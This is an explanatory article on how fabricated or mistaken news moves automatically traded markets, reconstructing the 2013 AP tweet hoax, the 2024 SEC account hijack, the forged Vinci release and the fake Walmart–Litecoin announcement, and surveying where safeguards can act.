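# False news and fabricated media in automated trading and other fast-reacting systems

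## How a news item becomes a trade

A false-news shock is a price move or automatic action set off by content that was fabricated, attributed to the wrong source or posted from a hijacked account. Markets for shares, futures and currencies respond to news within seconds, and much of that response is automated, so a false report can move a price before anyone checks it. In the best-known case, in April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and share prices dropped within minutes. The term also covers systems outside finance that act quickly on reports.

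### From a post to a feed

On Monday 7 April 2025, US share prices jumped on a false report that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in its new tariffs. At about 8:30 that morning, a Fox News host had asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, about such a pause. PolitiFact found that posts on X, starting at 10:11, greatly exaggerated his answer. Dozens of accounts with verification badges reshared the claim. According to Michigan Public (2025), an account called "Walter Bloomberg" then posted it to more than 850,000 followers. That account often repeats Bloomberg headlines but has no connection with Bloomberg News. Analysts on the business channel CNBC began discussing the pause, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC. Then the White House denied the report, and the Walter Bloomberg account deleted its post.

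At each step, the claim came from a more credible source but gained no new evidence. A trader who had seen the post, the television banner and the Reuters headline might have counted three sources, but Reuters had relied on CNBC, and NBC News reported that nobody could trace where the claim began. The trader lacked independent confirmation, meaning a second report that does not rely on the first.

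The price moves themselves contributed to the news coverage. CNBC said it had aired unconfirmed information while "chasing the news of the market moves". PolitiFact found that prices began to climb at 10:09, two minutes before the first posts. The headline may already have been circulating somewhere less public; one large account attributed it to an unnamed outlet. Or prices may have risen for some other reason, and the rumour then offered an explanation. Anyone reconstructing such an incident therefore can't assume that it began with the first visible post.

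News also passes between machines, faster than it passes between people. Data companies sell it in a form that trading programs can process directly. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which distributes Reuters news to financial firms, offers a headline feed with a delay of under three milliseconds, according to its *Machine Readable News and quantitative data* (2024). Bloomberg's feeds draw on its own newsroom, which produces over 5,000 stories a day, and on more than 175,000 web and social media sources, according to Markets Media's *Bloomberg Offers Customisable News for Systematic Trading* (2026). The feed includes social media posts themselves, according to InPublishing's *Bloomberg launches customizable real-time news feeds for enhanced systematic workflows*. A post can therefore reach a trading program without first passing through a newsroom.

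Many subscribers also buy news analytics software, which scores each item within a fraction of a second. RavenPack, a large provider, processes every article on the Dow Jones Newswire in about 300 milliseconds, according to *First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015). Its software identifies the companies in an article and gives each a relevance score from 0 to 100. A company that announces an acquisition scores 100, while the bank advising on the deal typically gets around 20. RavenPack advises clients to ignore anything with a relevance score below 90. A separate sentiment score runs from 0 for bad news to 100 for good, with 50 as neutral. LSEG's analytics add a novelty score, which helps to separate new information from repeats of earlier stories.

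Relevance, sentiment and novelty scores are useful, but they don't estimate whether a story is true. A fabricated report that fire has destroyed a manufacturer's main plant should score as highly relevant, very negative and new. Bloomberg's feed also includes an estimated probability that a story will move the market shortly after publication, and this forecast can be correct even when the story is false.

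### The order book

A subscriber's program uses a rule to turn scores into an order. A very simple rule would be to sell whenever relevance is at least 90 and sentiment is below 20. The order then goes to an exchange, where a computer matches it against the order book, the list of orders already waiting.

Most waiting orders are limit orders, which state a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. Orders to buy are bids, and orders to sell are offers, or asks. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the bid-ask spread. A market order has no price limit and trades at once against the orders in the book, starting with the best price. Among orders at the same price, the earliest usually trades first. The small book below follows an example in Hasbrouck's *Securities Trading* (2022), with one bid added far below the others.

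| Side | Price ($) | Shares |
|---|---:|---:|
| Offer | 50.12 | 1,000 |
| Offer | 50.11 | 500 |
| Offer | 50.10 | 400 |
| Bid | 50.05 | 1,000 |
| Bid | 50.04 | 500 |
| Bid | 50.03 | 400 |
| Bid | 49.50 | 2,000 |

Suppose a program sends a market order to sell 1,200 shares. It sells 1,000 at $50.05 and 200 at $50.04, and the best bid is now one cent lower. Traders say that such an order walks through the book. Now suppose the order is for 2,400 shares instead. It exhausts the three nearest bids, which total 1,900 shares, and sells the last 500 at $49.50. The price has fallen by 1.1 percent, and the spread has grown from five cents to sixty. The price fell because the order used up the bids near the old price, not because anyone decided that the company was worth less.

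How far a given order moves the price depends on liquidity, which the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) defines as the ease of buying and selling an asset. When liquidity is low, the same shock moves the price more. Market makers provide much of this liquidity. The *Market Maker* page of the SEC, the US securities regulator, defines a market maker as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock continuously at publicly quoted prices. It earns the spread by buying at the bid and selling at the offer.

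News threatens that business. A bid posted a moment before bad news is suddenly too high, and a faster trader can sell to the market maker at the old price. Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, use a model in which the spread settles where the two effects balance. In its simplest case, news shifts the value of a share by a fixed amount J, up or down, *a* times a minute, and ordinary investors arrive *b* times a minute. A slow market maker earns half the spread, s/2, from each investor and loses J − s/2 at each piece of news. Breaking even requires

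a × (J − s/2) = b × s/2, and so s = 2aJ / (a + b).

With ten investors a minute and one ten-cent jump a minute, the break-even spread is about 1.8 cents. With five such jumps a minute, it is 6.7 cents. The model's jumps are real changes in value, but in the first second after a headline, a market maker often cannot know whether the change is real. The risk of being caught by a price move is the same, so the market maker needs the same protection, either a wider spread or no quote at all.

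### Readers of news, followers of prices and vanishing quotes

Three sorts of program matter in a false-news shock, and they respond to different things.

Programs that read news act on the headline or on its scores, and they can be the first to turn a false report into orders. The newest are language-model trading agents, in which a large language model reads news and market data and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. In *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2025) contrasted older algorithms, which have limited flexibility, with generative AI that can devise and carry out strategies opaque to humans. Cook added that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had recently reminded its members that they must be able to explain and reproduce what their algorithms do on the exchange.

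A much larger share of fast trading responds only to prices. *High Frequency Trading*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes high-frequency traders as firms whose computers place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, generally for a small profit per trade. They react mainly to quotes and prices, von Beschwitz and colleagues point out, and the third of a second that RavenPack needs is slow by their standards. Because their programs don't read headlines, they can't at first distinguish a price drop caused by a false report from one with a good reason behind it. Stop-loss orders, which are investors' instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, work the same way. Retracting the headline affects these programs only through its effect on the price.

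Finally, market makers can deepen a fall without selling anything, by cancelling their bids. Suppose the bids at $50.05 and $50.04 in the book above belong to market makers whose programs cancel them when the headline appears. The order to sell 1,200 shares, which had moved the price by a cent, now sells 400 shares at $50.03 and 800 at $49.50. Before the cancellations, an order twice that size ended at the same price. The market makers need not believe the report, since a fair chance that it is true is reason enough to cancel. Firms that cancel too slowly are "overrun", in the industry's word, and have reason to quote more cautiously next time. Baldauf and Mollner found that the spread on a Toronto-listed fund widened after the false Associated Press tweet.

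These are roles rather than types of firm, and one firm can fill several at once. When news arrives in Baldauf and Mollner's model, the fast market maker cancels its own quotes, trades against the outdated quotes of others and posts new quotes at the new price. An investigator therefore can't infer from a firm's registration as a market maker what its computers did in the seconds after the news.

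Price-following and withdrawal can do great damage without a false report. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and rebounded within about half an hour. *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, in the trade publication FOW, covered regulators' preliminary findings that automated stop-loss orders and the withdrawal of electronic market makers may have made the crash worse. The final report concluded that interaction between automated programs "can quickly erode liquidity", according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It also warned that heavy trading is not a reliable sign of liquidity, because a market can be very busy while the order book is nearly empty.

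None of this makes automated trading harmful on balance. It has improved liquidity in normal conditions, though some types may worsen periods of stress, according to the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020). Cook describes research showing that fast algorithms can cause excess volatility and mispricing when they respond to a common signal, but also studies in which their correlated trading brought prices closer to the right level. A false headline is a common signal, so the first finding seems more relevant while people still believe the headline. Once a denial appears, fast trading helps bring the price back.

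### What is false: the content, the source or the account

False-news shocks differ in where the deception lies, and the difference decides which checks can work.

Sometimes a news item is false but its author posts it from their own account, without impersonating anyone. In August 2026 the Sichuan office of China's securities regulator penalised an investor who had used AI tools to write false articles about a producer of soda ash while trading soda ash futures. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), reported that four articles on 28 November 2023 described a boiler failure that would stop production for at least six months. Two days later, thirteen more claimed that an earthquake had damaged the plant. The regulator confiscated a profit of 85,000 yuan and fined the investor a further 400,000. The articles had fewer than 9,000 reads in total by the day after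 each batch appeared, and the profit does not prove that they moved the price. A check on who posted the articles would have found nothing wrong, so only evidence about the plant could have exposed them.

In other cases, somebody puts a company's or news agency's name on a message it never issued. A fake press release announcing a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin briefly drove up Litecoin's price, as Julian (2026) recounts in *Disinformation*. (Julian dates this to 2020, but the linked news report is from September 2021.) Calling the supposed issuer or checking its website may be enough to expose the fake.

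False messages from a hijacked account, like the Associated Press account in April 2013, are the hardest to catch by checking the source. The message comes from the real account, but an intruder controls it. A program that trusts a list of approved accounts will accept the message just as it would a genuine one.

Synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text generated or altered with AI, can fill any of these roles, but so can media made without AI. In the soda ash case, AI tools helped one person publish seventeen articles in three days, while the Associated Press hoax was a single short sentence that did not require AI. AI-written text is also not a sign of falsehood, since LSEG's *Human generated. Machine readable* lists AI-generated news briefs among the legitimate sources it sells to clients.

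An honest mistake can have the same effect as a fabrication, so a trading firm that guards only against forgery will still be exposed. CNBC and Reuters did not intend to deceive anyone about tariffs, and whoever first distorted Hassett's answer may not have either. Julian also cites a case that involved no false statement, in which shares of Signal Advance soared in 2021 because buyers confused the company with the messaging app Signal. Software can make similar errors, and von Beschwitz and colleagues found brief price distortions after articles that RavenPack had wrongly scored as relevant.

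### Where a safeguard can act

The machine part of the chain, from feed to order, can take less than a second. A safeguard that depends on human judgment therefore has to work before the report reaches the feed, or else something automatic has to hold back trading until a person can look. In order of time, the opportunities are these:

1. Before the post, the account's owner and the platform can make it harder to hijack.
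2. At pickup, a newsroom or reposting account can check provenance, the evidence of who issued a piece of content and how anyone has altered it since.
3. In the feed, the data company can choose which sources to carry and mark stories that merely repeat an earlier one.
4. Before the order, a trading firm can impose a verification delay, a deliberate wait between reading a report and acting on it. It can also require independent confirmation, or limit how much it will stake on a single report.
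5. In the quotes, a market maker can trade less or widen its spread until staff have investigated, a use that LSEG suggests for its news scores. This protects the firm but leaves less liquidity for everyone else.
6. At the exchange, a circuit breaker can pause trading when prices move beyond a set limit. Baldauf and Mollner judged that a larger move in April 2013 would probably have triggered one, or the safety thresholds in traders' own programs. Smaller shocks pass underneath.
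7. Afterwards, the supposed source can issue a denial, publishers can correct their reports, exchanges can cancel some trades, and regulators can punish whoever was responsible.

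## Reconstructing an incident: the Associated Press tweet of April 2013

On Tuesday 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by almost 1 percent in a little over two minutes, and recovered about as quickly after journalists called the report a hoax. Few false-news shocks are easier to reconstruct, because the exact time of the post is published, traders had no warning of it, and the fall ended before people had much time to intervene. Baldauf and Mollner chose the event partly for these reasons when they studied how fast and slow traders respond to news.

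### How the hackers got in

The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. The most detailed account of the intrusion comes from a US grand jury, in *Indictment USA v. Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar* (2018), filed in the District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. It alleges that the group emailed Associated Press employees from a hijacked account at unhcr.org, the domain of the United Nations refugee agency. At least one employee followed a link in the email and entered a work password on a site the hackers controlled. The hackers used it to get into the Associated Press's Twitter account, changed that account's password and posted the false report. Eight days earlier, they had allegedly used an address on the same domain to collect the passwords of more than 40 National Public Radio employees.

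The allegations were untested in court when the grand jury made them, and The Washington Times (2018) reported that both accused men were at large. But accounts from the day of the hack support the alleged method. The Associated Press said the hack followed phishing attempts on its corporate network, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). AP reporter Mike Baker tweeted that some staff had received an "impressively disguised phishing email" less than an hour before the hack, as DW reported in *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. The refugee agency's address appears only in the indictment.

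The post's style was a visible clue that it was fake. It used capital letters where the agency would not and called the president "Barack Obama" instead of "President Obama" or "Obama", according to Carrier Management (2013).

### Four times to establish

An investigator needs to know when the false report was first published, when it was first reliably denied, when the price was lowest and when it recovered. The times for this incident are listed below in New York time.

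| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:07:50 | The false report appears |
| About 13:10 | Share prices reach their low |
| 13:10:02 | An Associated Press reporter tweets that hackers have taken over the account |
| 13:10:06 | A White House correspondent tweets that the account seems hacked |
| About 13:13 | The S&P 500 share index is back near its earlier level |

The first publication is easy to identify in this case because the hackers invented the report and no earlier version is known. During the tariff rumour of 2025, by contrast, prices began to rise before the first visible posts.

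The first denial came from the personal account of Sam Hananel, an Associated Press writer. The hackers had changed the password of the agency's main account, so it could not post a correction there. The agency suspended its Twitter accounts, and the main one stayed offline for about 20 hours, according to iMediaEthics. Four seconds after Hananel's post, Evan McMorris-Santoro wrote from the White House basement that the account seemed hacked. This counts as independent confirmation, since McMorris-Santoro was in the building and did not need to rely on the agency. Spokesmen for the Associated Press and the White House also denied the report within minutes, Daily Maverick (2013) reported. An investigator who looked only for official statements might date the first denial too late and wrongly conclude that prices recovered before anyone had contradicted the report.

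Some traders may have known even earlier that the tweet was false. Jonathan Corpina, who worked on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, immediately phoned a client two blocks from the White House. The client was looking at the building and saw nothing happening, according to Wang, Kisling and Lam (2013), in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans*. A public denial therefore marks only the latest time at which the first traders could have learned the truth.

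This makes it hard to say what stopped the fall. Baldauf and Mollner found that prices fell for "just over two minutes" after 13:07:50, which puts the low within seconds of the first denial. If the low came first, buyers who doubted the report had already halted the fall; otherwise, the denial may have halted it. The published figures are too coarse to show which came first, which matters for judging how much a quick correction helps.

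Prices recovered faster than liquidity, so the recovery time depends on which is measured. The S&P 500 stood at about 1,578 before the post, fell to 1,563.03 by 13:10 and recovered within three minutes, according to Wang and colleagues. The VIX, an index of the volatility that options traders expect, jumped from 13.6 to 14.87 and fell back over the same three minutes. The bid-ask spread on the fund that Baldauf and Mollner tracked had nearly always been one cent, the minimum, before the post, and was occasionally higher afterwards.

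### Clocks and the choice of security

Estimates of when the selling began differ by almost two minutes. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) reports that Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, put the first reaction by high-frequency traders 15 seconds after the tweet. A blog post, *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, used charts from a trading platform to put the start of the sell-off two minutes after the tweet.

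Rounding could explain the whole gap. The blog gave the time of the tweet as 1:07 p.m., dropping the 50 seconds from 13:07:50. A trade 15 seconds after the tweet, at 13:08:05, would appear at 13:09 on a chart that labels each minute of trades with the time the minute ends. The 15-second delay would then look like two minutes.

Better data reduce this problem but do not remove it. The Toronto Stock Exchange stamps its trades to the second, but Baldauf and Mollner were unsure how well its clock matched Twitter's. They therefore began their first window at 13:07:40, ten seconds before the post, to avoid missing the fastest reactions, which they wanted to study. If the window includes a few ordinary trades from before the news, they only dilute the measured effect.

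The investigator also has to choose which security and which price to measure. Baldauf and Mollner used XSP, the largest fund on the Toronto exchange that tracks the S&P 500. It removes the effect of the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars, so its price mainly follows US shares. They tracked the mid price, halfway between the best bid and the best offer. The price of the last trade can jump between the bid and the offer even when neither has moved. The mid price fell from C$18.085 to C$17.915, which they reported as a 0.95 percent drop, though dividing by the starting price gives 0.94 percent. SPY, a much larger US fund that tracks the same index, fell by 0.97 percent on the NASDAQ exchange, more than its average range of 0.85 percent over an entire trading day in early 2013.

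Other choices produce quite different results. Wang and colleagues reported that the main index of Canadian shares fell by only 0.3 percent. Of the 2,367 securities in Baldauf and Mollner's Toronto data, 489 fell between 13:07:40 and 13:10:00, 219 rose, 1,405 did not move, and 254 lacked a usable price at the start or end of that period. Mining shares tended to rise while bank shares fell. An average across the exchange would have hidden much of this variation.

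### Fast and slow brokers

Baldauf and Mollner studied who supplied liquidity while the report was still believable. They published the study in the *Journal of Financial Markets* in 2022, but the results here are from the December 2016 version. Toronto's data identify the broker on each side of most trades. There were 89 named brokers, and Baldauf and Mollner treated all anonymous trades as coming from a single additional broker.

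Baldauf and Mollner had to infer how fast each broker was. They looked at every moment that morning when the best bid rose or the best offer fell, and checked which brokers' waiting orders filled the first 100 lots traded at the new price. (A lot is usually 100 shares.) A fast broker's orders should reach the front of the queue more often, and so fill more of these lots. Baldauf and Mollner then rescaled each broker's share of these lots so that the slowest broker scored 0 and the fastest scored 1.

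They then compared three time windows:

- The morning, from 9:30:00 to 13:07:40, provides the baseline.
- The next 30 seconds, to 13:08:10, cover the first reaction.
- The last window, to 13:10:00, covers trading after the fastest firms had updated their quotes, and ends just before the denials.

Relative to the morning, faster brokers' waiting orders filled fewer trades in the 30-second window than slower brokers' did. For two brokers 0.7 apart on the speed scale, the difference was about 12 lots a second. In the last window, the faster broker instead supplied about 46 more lots a second. Over both windows, the faster broker gained C$0.79 a second from its waiting orders relative to the slower one. This fits the paper's model, in which fast market makers are the first to cancel outdated quotes and post new ones.

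The Toronto exchange requires some brokers, called designated market makers, to keep spreads narrow on average. After accounting for speed, Baldauf and Mollner found no systematic sign that these brokers behaved differently from others. They may have failed to step in, or they may not have needed to because other traders supplied enough liquidity.

Baldauf and Mollner calculated the C$0.79 by valuing every trade at the mid price at 13:10:00, before the market had learned of the hoax, because they wanted to know how traders profit from real information. The figure therefore doesn't show who made money in the end. Suppose a market maker's bid bought 100 shares of XSP at C$17.98 during the fall. At the low of C$17.915, the purchase shows a loss of C$6.50. If the firm still held the shares when the price returned to C$18.085, it had gained C$10.50. A firm that sold at C$17.98 would show a profit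 at 13:10 and a loss a few minutes later. The total is tiny, at about C$110 over the 140 seconds.

A more serious problem with the comparison between fast and slow brokers is that the speed score is almost a measure of size. Its correlation with a broker's total trading volume was 0.98, and the only two of the 90 brokers that scored above 0.8 normally supplied 38 percent of the liquidity between them. The study adjusts for each broker's usual level of trading, but a large broker's trading also changes by more lots when the whole market speeds up or slows down.

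The study's totals suggest that this matters a great deal. Trading on the exchange averaged about 127 lots a second in the morning, 38 in the 30-second window and 450 in the last window. A broker with a constant 19 percent share would have supplied about 17 fewer lots a second in the 30-second window and about 60 more in the last. The estimated differences between a broker scoring 0 and one scoring 1 are similar, at 16.5 fewer and 66 more, so most of the pattern could have appeared even if fast brokers had taken no business from slow ones. The same objection applies to the C$0.79.

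Two other results avoid this problem. Liquidity became slightly more concentrated among a few brokers after the post. The measure of concentration depends on brokers' shares of trading, not on the total, but it does not identify which brokers gained. Each lot filled by a waiting order also did about 2 cents worse in the 30-second window than in the morning, and about 2 cents better in the last window. For SPY on NASDAQ, the figures were 53 US cents worse and 39 cents better. These results are good evidence that quotes left standing in the first half-minute lost money against the 13:10 price. The evidence that fast brokers escaped those losses at the expense of slow ones is weaker than the headline estimates suggest.

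### The $136 billion loss

The most quoted number from the incident is a loss of about $136 billion. Reuters explained how it arose, in a story that Daily Maverick published as *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013). The S&P 500 fell by 14.6 points, or 0.93 percent, when the companies in the index were worth about $14.6 trillion:

$14.6 trillion × 0.0093 ≈ $136 billion.

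The calculation can also be reversed to check a reported loss. A loss of $136 billion from a fall of 0.9 percent implies that the market was worth about $15 trillion.

Other reports gave different totals. WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* put the S&P 500's loss at $121 billion. That implies a fall of only 0.83 percent, so the start or end time may have been different. New Statesman (2014) gave almost $200 billion for "the broader market". Wang and colleagues put the whole US market at $18 trillion, and 1 percent of that is $180 billion, so the New Statesman figure is roughly consistent with the others. Anyone who quotes a loss should say which shares and what period it covers.

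These totals were calculated by applying a price set by the relatively few shares that changed hands to every share in existence, so they don't measure what investors actually lost. An investor who had $100,000 in a fund that tracked the S&P 500 and did nothing had a paper loss of $930 at the low. A few minutes later, the holding was worth about $100,000 again.

Suppose the same investor had a stop-loss order that sold everything at the low. The investor would have received $99,070 and taken a permanent loss, because buying back the same holding after the recovery would have required another $930. Whoever bought at the low and held on would have gained the same $930. Rick Fier, a trading director at Conifer Securities, told Wang and colleagues that he bought some stock during the dip. Losses like the investor's move money from sellers to buyers, and their total depends on how much people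 traded at the false prices.

That total was far smaller than $136 billion. Baldauf and Mollner found that SPY traded on NASDAQ at a rate of 2.5 million shares a minute immediately after the post, 37 times the earlier rate. If that rate had held throughout the fall, and every seller had received the lowest price, about $1.50 below the earlier one, sellers would have lost roughly $8 million. Sales on other exchanges, in futures and in individual shares would add to this, but $136 billion is about 17,000 times as much. It is unclear who bore the losses. Hunsader told Gandel that nobody "really gets killed" in such episodes and suggested that the cost fell in small amounts on mutual funds and other slow traders.

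A paper loss can still cause real losses by triggering stop-loss orders or by prompting lenders to demand cash from investors who trade with borrowed money. The longer people believe a false report, the more of the paper loss becomes permanent this way.

### What public data leave out

Public data cannot show which orders came from programs that had read the tweet. An exchange records the price, size and time of an order but not the reason for it. On NASDAQ, Baldauf and Mollner could have identified the broker behind the waiting order for at most 0.86 percent of the SPY lots traded. Toronto's records are much better for identifying brokers, but a large broker there may act for small investors, pension funds and high-frequency firms at once.

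More precise clocks at the exchange would not be enough to identify which orders came from programs that read the tweet. NASDAQ stamps each message to the nanosecond, but the published time of the tweet is exact only to the second, and a trading program can read an item and send an order in less than a second. Once programs that only follow prices join the selling, their orders look the same as those from programs that read the tweet.

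Programs that held back are even harder to identify. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) reports that some firms' programs looked for confirmation elsewhere, found none and stopped trading. These firms may appear in the trading record only as missing trades, which could equally mean that they had no interest in trading at the time. Completed trades are therefore weak evidence of how many programs read the report and rejected it.

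Investigators with legal powers can request more information. *US regulators looking at dealing with social media* (2013) reported that the US futures regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the FBI were looking into the incident by the end of April. But on 6 May, Rogow reported that regulators had not identified the firm or firms whose responses to the tweet set off the fall. Rogow nonetheless blamed a program that searched for keywords, while Hunsader thought people had made the first trades.

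Settling that question would require records that trading firms hold privately. For each order, an investigator would need to know which news item or price change prompted it, when that information reached the program, and when the program sent the order. A firm that does not save these details at the time may be unable to explain its own trades.

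## Hijacked accounts and false company announcements

The Associated Press hoax of 2013 worked because readers trusted the account it came from. In January 2024, intruders exploited the same kind of trust by taking over the X account of the SEC, the US securities regulator. Forgers of company announcements can often avoid a break-in by imitating a company's email address or opening an account in its name.

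### The false bitcoin approval of January 2024

In early January 2024, investors were waiting for the SEC to decide whether funds that hold bitcoin could trade on US exchanges. At 4:11 p.m. New York time on 9 January, an intruder used the SEC's X account to falsely announce that the agency had approved them. According to the SEC (2024), the intruder added a second post about two minutes later, containing only bitcoin's trading symbol, and then deleted it.

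At 4:26, SEC staff used the account of Gary Gensler, then the agency's chair, to warn that the announcement was unauthorised. They posted a correction on the SEC's own account at 4:42. But they could establish only that the intruder lost access between 4:40 and 5:30, so readers could not be sure who had written the correction, which made the warning on Gensler's account better evidence.

Bitcoin rose about 2.7 percent after the false post, from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, then fell almost 6 percent to around $45,200 after the denial, according to Fortune's *Alabama man pleads guilty to role in SEC social media account hack* (2025). It ended about 3 percent below where it began, though it should have returned to roughly that price if traders had merely stopped believing the post. Some traders may have concluded that approval was less likely than they had thought, and others may have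 bought with borrowed money and had to sell as the price dropped, but the published prices aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Many traders already expected the approval, which probably kept the rise small, and the SEC granted it the next day. The false post was therefore plausible, but checking the SEC's website would have exposed it. The agency publishes its decisions there first and uses social media only to draw attention to them. A trading firm that knew this could have treated any SEC post as unconfirmed until the matching order appeared on the site. The missing order was strong evidence that the post was false, because a genuine post would have come after the order. For most claims, a missing confirmation is weak evidence of falsehood, because the confirmation may be late.

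The intruders used what investigators call a SIM swap, which did not require entering the SEC's computers. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*, Eric Council Jr., of Athens, Alabama, used a fake identity card to get a replacement SIM card for the phone number linked to the account. A SIM card ties a number to a particular phone, so Council now received the codes for resetting the account's password. He shared them with accomplices, one of whom took over the account and published the false post.

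The account also lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. SEC staff asked X to switch it off in July 2023 because they had trouble logging in, and it stayed off until after the attack six months later. X said its own systems had not failed, The Record reported. Two senators called the SEC's lapse "inexcusable" and asked the agency's inspector general to investigate, according to *Wyden, Lummis Urge Investigation into Hack of SEC Social Media Account* (2024), from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

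The missing protection might not have stopped the attack. Some versions send the second code by text message, and the conspirators were already receiving the account's text messages. The Justice Department notes that criminals carry out SIM swaps to defeat such protection. A second step that did not depend on the phone number would have been much harder to get past.

Council pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft. In May a federal judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $50,000, about the amount he admitted receiving for SIM swapping. The Justice Department said the plot was meant to manipulate bitcoin's price, but when it announced the sentence it did not name the accomplices or say how much anyone had made from trading.

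### The forged Vinci release of November 2016

On Tuesday 22 November 2016, forgers moved the share price of Vinci, a large French construction company, by emailing news agencies a press release in its name, without taking over any account. They claimed that an internal audit had uncovered accounting irregularities, that Vinci had really made losses in 2015 and the first half of 2016, and that it had dismissed its finance director.

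The Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), France's market regulator, reconstructed the next few minutes in its *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019). The table combines the AMF's times with those in Vinci's account (2016), all in Paris time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05 | News agencies receive the forged release |
| 16:06:04 | Bloomberg publishes its first headline |
| 16:08 | A colleague warns the two Bloomberg journalists responsible |
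| 16:10 | Vinci's spokesman denies the release by phone |
| 16:14:07 | Bloomberg starts to delete and correct its headlines |
| 16:15 | Trading stops, with the shares down more than 18 percent |
| 16:19 | Trading resumes and the price rebounds |
| 16:27 | A second forged release arrives |
| 16:49 | Vinci posts a written denial on its website |

Vinci's shares fell 18.28 percent in the eight minutes after Bloomberg's first headlines. They recovered most of the loss once trading resumed, but still closed more than 4 percent down, according to the AMF. The Associated Press hoax had moved the whole US market by less than 1 percent. A report about one company's accounts can move that company's share price far more, and the Vinci report also went uncorrected for longer.

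According to Vinci, the agencies repeated its denial immediately, but Bloomberg took about four minutes by the AMF's times. During that time, Bloomberg's staff had the denial while their false headlines remained on clients' screens. It is unclear how much of the fall came in this period. Other newsrooms may have been slower still, since Bloomberg was the first news organisation to expose the forgery, according to a letter supporting it from RCFP (2021), a US press-freedom group. Dow Jones also carried the story, but from the same email.

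The forgers built a fake Vinci website, gave the correct names of executives and auditors, and named Vinci's real spokesman as the press contact. Bloomberg told the AMF that only the contact's mobile number and the address gave the forgery away. The address ended in vinci.group instead of the domain of Vinci's real website. A journalist who called the number in the email might have reached the forgers. Bloomberg's staff tried both that number and the contact details they already had, which were safer to use for checking.

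Checking was quick once it began. The colleague who raised the alarm had previously covered Vinci and remembered a forgery from June 2014. Vinci's *Urgent* (2014) describes that earlier fake release, which claimed that several of the group's managers were in police custody. A brief look at the new release revealed the wrong domain, and the spokesman's denial came about two minutes after the warning. The two journalists had begun publishing about a minute after the 590-word release arrived, and the AMF concluded that they could not have read it all.

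Bloomberg already had software that checked where emails came from, but it did not help. The tool showed email from approved addresses in green and email from unknown addresses in red. Bloomberg was still introducing it, and had entered addresses for only eight of the forty companies in the CAC 40, France's main share index. Vinci was not one of the eight, so a genuine Vinci release would also have appeared in red, as would releases from 31 other leading companies. A warning that appears on most genuine messages does little to help staff spot forgeries, and they soon learn to ignore it. Journalists could dismiss this one with a single click. One of the two journalists told investigators that they did not use the tool at all, and the other used it only for other functions.

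A false denial followed twenty minutes after the first forgery. It came from another imitation address and condemned the first release as disinformation, so a reader looking for a correction had good reason to believe it. But it denied only the dismissal of the finance director, not the accounting problems, and claimed that the forgers had misused information leaked from Vinci's offices, which could have suggested that the problems were real. Bloomberg published several more items after receiving it. Newsrooms therefore have to check a correction as carefully as the original report, and a trading program that automatically buys back on a denial needs the same safeguard.

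Vinci says it put its written denial on its website at 16:49 and sent it to the press at 17:02, but the AMF says the denial went up on the website at 17:02.

The forgers were still unidentified in March 2021, according to RCFP. *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024) reports that the AMF punished only Bloomberg and that France's highest court upheld the company's €3 million fine.

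### A real distributor and a false Walmart deal

On Monday 13 September 2021, GlobeNewswire, a service that companies use to send announcements to the media and investors, distributed a fake release about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. The release came through a trusted sender, whereas Vinci's forgers had to imitate one. GlobeNewswire later explained that someone had used a fraudulent user account, according to GOBankingRates' *Phony Litecoin-Walmart Partnership Announcement Has Fraud To Blame as Prices Tumble*.

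Litecoin jumped 34 percent, from about $170 to over $228, according to SlashGear's *Fake Walmart Litecoin Partnership Claim Briefly Pumps LTC* (2021). FOX Business' *Litecoin tumbles on fake Walmart press release* (2021) put the peak slightly higher, at $233.44. *Cryptos crash after Walmart says it doesn't plan to start accepting Litecoin* (Morris, 2021) reported late that morning that Litecoin had fallen below its price before the jump once Walmart denied the story. In percentage terms, the rise was more than twelve times as large as bitcoin's response to the false SEC post. Litecoin's market is much smaller, and a deal with Walmart was a surprise, whereas bitcoin traders had been waiting for the SEC's approval.

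A program that checked whether the release came from GlobeNewswire would have accepted it. The distributor's name showed only that somebody had obtained an account there, not that the account belonged to Walmart.

A trader who looked for a second source could also have been misled, because the official Twitter account of the Litecoin Foundation, which promotes the currency, had shared the announcement. The Foundation was the other party to the supposed partnership, so its post looked like confirmation. But the Foundation knew of no deal. It explained that a member of its social media team had been "a little too eager" and had shared the story.

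Asking the Litecoin Foundation or Walmart whether they had signed anything would have produced a different answer from reading the Foundation's Twitter account. Morris pointed out another clue in the release, a reference to a website that did not work. Walmart (2021) said that it had no relationship with Litecoin. GlobeNewswire told readers to disregard the release and said it had strengthened its checks on users. SlashGear reported that it was still unclear who was responsible.

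### Did a fake tweet sink Eli Lilly's shares?

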